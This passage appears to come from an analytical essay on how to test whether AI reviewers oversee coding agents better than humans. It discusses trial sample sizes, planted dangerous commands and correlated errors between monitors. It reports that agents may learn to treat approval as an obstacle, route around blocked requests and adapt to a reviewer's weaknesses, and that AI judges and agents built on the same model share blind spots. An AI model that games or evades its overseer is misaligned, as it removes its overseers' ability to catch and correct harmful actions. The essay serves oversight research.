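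Chance could explain the difference of 20, which is only 1.6 times its standard error, but is unlikely to explain the difference of 220, which is about five times its standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20, the company would need about 31,000 cases in each group.

A blocked agent can also try again, unlike a jailed defendant. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's agent finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its blocked requests. The AI reviewer gives the agent a reason for each refusal, while a person may just click "no". The overseer can therefore affect what happens next in ways other than the decision itself, which violates exclusion when each action is analyzed separately. A trial could avoid this by randomly assigning whole tasks to overseers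 and counting the harm done by the end of each task. It would then measure the combined effect of decisions and explanations. It would also have fewer independent cases, since one task can include dozens of requests.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) say randomised experiments are difficult in content moderation because leaving some users unmoderated exposes other people to harmful content, and because malicious users could exploit the randomisation. Choosing at random between two overseers is easier to defend, because every action still gets a review. But the company would have to stop randomising once it had good evidence that one overseer was worse.

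### How many cases would a trial need?

Serious harms may be much rarer than the 90 in 10,000 of the example. Suppose human reviewers let through one harmful action in every 10,000 cases, and the AI lets through half as many. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00005, the number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 470,000.

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Khosravi and Huo use the same principle to plan their replays, with the number of tasks proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gap. On average, all 940,000 cases together would contain only about 70 harmful approvals. If both rates were a tenth as high, the trial would need ten times as many cases.

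A leniency design with reviewers whose approval rates differed by 10 percentage points would need roughly a hundred times as many, or about 47 million per group.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when one AI makes all the decisions. A hundred human reviewers have different weaknesses, but an AI that misjudges one kind of action will probably misjudge it every time. Suppose the AI's harmful approvals come in batches of ten with a shared cause, while the humans' are independent. The variance of the AI's total would then be ten times as large, and the trial would need about 1.9 million cases per group. Even a trial that large could miss a weakness that none of its cases exposed.

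Companies also keep changing their AI reviewers. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic cases, Anthropic improved it. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A trial long enough to measure rare harms might evaluate a version that was no longer in use.

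### Planting dangerous actions

Researchers can avoid both the rarity and the missing outcomes by planting actions known to be dangerous. If one overseer misses 20% of them and the other 10%, about 200 planted actions per group are enough to detect the difference. Halving the share missed would halve the harm, and detecting an improvement that large took 470,000 ordinary cases.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest comparison of this kind. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The AI reviewer judged the same commands. The table is derived from Anthropic's published totals.

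| | AI blocked | AI approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the AI caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 5% of the commands that the AI missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

This is strong evidence that the AI is better at spotting obvious dangers than people clicking through prompts, but weaker evidence about expert overseers. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and their job was to write code rather than to review an agent. People can be more careful when reviewing an agent's work. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval.

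A smaller experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), produced a different result. In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another left the decision to an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, such as always allowing the agent to spend money or always requiring it to ask first.

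The group with standing rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions. That was 20.1 percentage points less than the people who reviewed each action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer, which implies that human review blocked about 6 points more than the AI. The 95% intervals on the two published differences each extend more than 11 points either way, so the experiment can't show whether human or AI review is better, but the AI clearly didn't have the enormous advantage it had over Anthropic's testers. Supervision was the main task for Yan's participants, and the excessive actions were less obviously dangerous.

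Planted actions test an overseer only on the dangers that researchers thought to include. OpenAI's reviewer blocked 99.3% of synthetic cases involving malicious text meant to take control of the agent, but only 90.3% of those in which an agent overstepped its instructions while trying to help. An overseer's average score therefore depends on the mix of dangers in the test, and nobody knows what mix occurs in real use.

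Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. These sessions are more realistic, but the users chose their reviewer, and people who trust the AI with their permissions may give their agents different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred across all sessions with each kind of reviewer.

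### Harm that nobody notices

A court knows when a defendant misses a hearing, but the harm from bad code may appear months later, or nobody may ever trace it to the action that caused it.

If people notice half of all harmful actions, whoever approved them, the comparison still identifies the better overseer. In the example with 10,000 cases each, recorded harms would fall from 90 to 45 for the human reviewers and from 70 to 35 for the AI, so the AI's lead would shrink from 20 to 10. The larger danger is that the chance of noticing a harmful action depends on who approved it. Suppose people later notice 80% of the harmful actions that a colleague approved, because someone remembers them, but only 50% of those that an AI approved. If the human reviewers let through 90 and the AI lets through 120, the records will show 72 for the humans and 60 for the AI, so the AI will look better even though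 it let through more. A company could avoid this by inspecting a random sample of approved actions from both groups equally thoroughly.

An overseer's confidence is a poor substitute for inspection. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people working with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's output had a defect but no visible sign of failure, and participants who missed the defect were often highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

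Undetected harm also affects the test sets that companies collect from real use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing an earlier version of its reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it can't show whether an AI is much better or worse than people at catching what they overlook.

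### When the agent responds to its overseer

Unlike defendants, who can't adapt their behaviour before arrest to the judge they will later face, an AI agent may learn during a task what its overseer accepts. Its developer may also train later versions on tasks that the same overseer reviewed. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat approval as another obstacle. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and stops the agent after repeated refusals.

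This weakens the cancellation argument for single actions, which assumes that both overseers receive the same number of harmful requests on average. Suppose agents make 100 harmful requests in the human group but 150 in the AI group, because they have adjusted to the AI. If the human reviewers block 10 of the 100 and the AI blocks 80 of the 150, the AI blocks 70 more harmful actions than the humans but lets through only 20 fewer (70 compared with 90). Counting harm over whole randomly assigned tasks gives the right total in this case, because it includes the effect of the agents' response.

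But the total accounts only for adjustment during the trial. Developers have little reason to train agents to satisfy an AI that reviews a tenth of all tasks, but if it reviews every task, agents may adapt to its weaknesses. The same problem arises when an AI replaces all the judges in a court, except that a developer can retrain an agent much faster than offenders as a group change their habits. A company would need to repeat the trial after each major change to the agent.

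An agent that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it otherwise would. This is less of a problem with random routing during ordinary work than with a simulation, because the tasks are real and nothing needs to distinguish the trial from normal use.

AI overseers can respond to their circumstances too. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested how AI judges respond when told that their verdicts will have consequences, such as a model's retraining or withdrawal. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges became more lenient or didn't change. An AI's leniency score from a laboratory test may therefore not apply when its decisions have real consequences.

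### A better average can hide a worse disaster

An overseer that approves fewer harmful actions can still allow more damage. If each of the 90 harmful actions that the humans approve costs $1,000, the total is $90,000. If 69 of the 70 that the AI approves cost $1,000 each and the other destroys a database worth $1 million, the total is $1,069,000, more than ten times as much.

A trial may contain no such event. If none occurs in 10,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 (the 95% confidence limit). At that rate, a company that reviews a million actions a year would have about 300 disasters a year.

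Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This resembles the earlier finding that an algorithm should decide some bail cases and leave others to judges, although here people keep the most serious cases rather than the medium-risk ones. There is little direct evidence that people review these changes better than AI does. The advice makes sense mainly because mistakes do more harm in these cases and a person who reviews only a few actions can spend more time on each.

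The comparison also covers only the actions that reach a reviewer. In an illustrative example from OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the AI reviewer, which refused seven. The other 9,280 ran inside a restricted environment without review. A trial comparing two reviewers can't show whether the restrictions make those actions safe.

### Agreement with other reviewers

Since random trials are difficult, researchers often test AI overseers in other ways. The easiest is to check whether the AI agrees with human reviewers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal version of this check that needs at least three people and only 50 to 100 examples.

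The test leaves out one person at a time. For each example, it checks whether the AI or the omitted person agrees more closely with the remaining people. The AI beats that person if it does at least as well as they do significantly more often than they do at least as well as the AI, after an allowance for the cost of human work. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the people.

This is reasonable for tasks such as labelling the tone of a review, where the typical human answer is close to what we mean by the right one. It can fail badly for oversight. Suppose three reviewers each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. On a set of such commands, an AI that approved everything would agree with a reviewer 86% of the time, while two reviewers would agree with each other only 76% of the time, so the AI would probably pass despite catching nothing. An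 AI that caught 89% of the commands would agree with a reviewer only about 22% of the time and would fail.

OpenAI's measure of how often its reviewer interrupts users has a milder form of this weakness. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved. This suggests it rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but some of those requests may have deserved a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. OpenAI tested safety separately on synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

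### Do human reviewers know something the AI doesn't?

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test whether experts' judgements contain information about the outcome that the recorded features lack. If they don't, the outcome and the expert's judgement should be unrelated among cases with the same features:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's judgement and X is the set of recorded features.

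The procedure pairs cases with the same or nearly the same features, then swaps the two expert judgements within each pair with probability one half. It repeats this many times and counts how often the shuffled judgements predict outcomes as well as the real ones. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffled versions do as well, the experts probably know something that isn't in the files.

Alur and colleagues applied this test to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the physicians' decisions about whom to admit to hospital, but those decisions still contained information the score lacked. The test can therefore show whether replacing the expert would lose information, but not who should decide.

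Reviewers of coding agents probably have information of this kind, because users know what they meant by a vague instruction and that may not be recorded anywhere. Anthropic found that in most of the dangerous actions its earlier AI reviewer had missed, the AI had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic therefore acknowledged that the AI may be a step backwards for people who already check every action carefully.

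Selective labels are also a problem when applying the test to oversight, because the test needs the outcome of both cases in a pair and a blocked action has no outcome. Researchers could instead ask human reviewers for opinions on planted actions, or on actions that someone else had already approved.

### Would a combination do better?

If people and AI make different mistakes, a combination could outperform either alone. Three related studies tested this on tasks with known answers, such as checking facts and detecting deception. Each looked for a rule that would send some cases to people and the rest to an AI.

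In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) covered knowledge, long documents and deception. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used 3,957 items, including possibly unsafe plans by AI agents.

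| | Humans | AI | Combination compared with the better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | +1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | +0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | −0.3 points on average |

The human figures are majority or most common answers. Combining people and AI worked best where the AI was less confident in the answers it was likely to get wrong. Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the AI was least sure. People got 71.3% of these right, and the AI got 60.5%. Xu and colleagues found that their AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence couldn't be used to pick out the cases where people would help.

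A larger gain was possible in the study by Shi and colleagues. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect rule would have reached 78.0%, but none of the rules tested reliably identified those items.

Showing people the AI's answers didn't solve this. When raters saw three possible answers from an AI, their accuracy on items that the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, it fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The comparison wasn't fully randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. Jain and colleagues had more success showing people only search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict. Combined with sending people only the uncertain cases, this raised accuracy to 91.3%, but the help stopped working as people gained practice.

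Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, give a reason to be cautious about apparent gains from people working with an AI. They re-analysed an earlier success and suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. This improves average performance but provides no check on the AI where it knows more than the person. In their own main experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong.

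Jain, Xu, Shi and their colleagues all recruited raters online, and expert overseers might do considerably better.

### Do the overseer and the agent make the same mistakes?

An AI overseer may be more accurate than a person but still provide less protection if it fails on the same cases as the agent. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and an AI, and of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models from different companies.

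More accurate models agree more often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of shared errors has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions and both be wrong on 1%. If they instead agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5%. Using the second model to check the first would then miss over five times as many errors as it would if their errors were independent.

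In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and applied it to 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after controlling for accuracy. The researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, using models that are now old, so their measurements may not apply to the review of an agent's actions.

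More recent evidence does concern agents. *SEAM* (2026) gave models harmful tasks on a computer and also asked each model, looking at the same screen, whether the task should go ahead. In one configuration, the model would have approved 29 of the 448 harmful tasks as a reviewer (6%), but 27 of the 227 that it carried out as an agent (12%). In all five configurations, the share was higher for the tasks the model carried out. Testing an overseer on a general set of harmful tasks would therefore overstate how well it catches the harmful actions of an agent built on the same model.

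Using several AI reviewers may not help much. *OSReward* (2026) found that AI judges of computer tasks differed in strictness, but every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as a success. That mistake made up two thirds of all errors. A leniency design could use the differences in strictness to learn about outcomes, but a panel of such judges would still tend to accept the same unfinished tasks.

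Shared mistakes distort a comparison most when an AI also records the outcomes. If that AI has the same weaknesses as the AI overseer, the harms the overseer let through are the ones it is least likely to record, so the overseer will look better than it is. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions graded harm with a model, so its result could be too favourable to the AI reviewer, although nobody has measured by how much. Simple rules can catch some of what AI graders miss. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two AI judges both passed all ten cases in which human annotators agreed that an agent had committed to an action too early, while a rule-based check flagged all ten.
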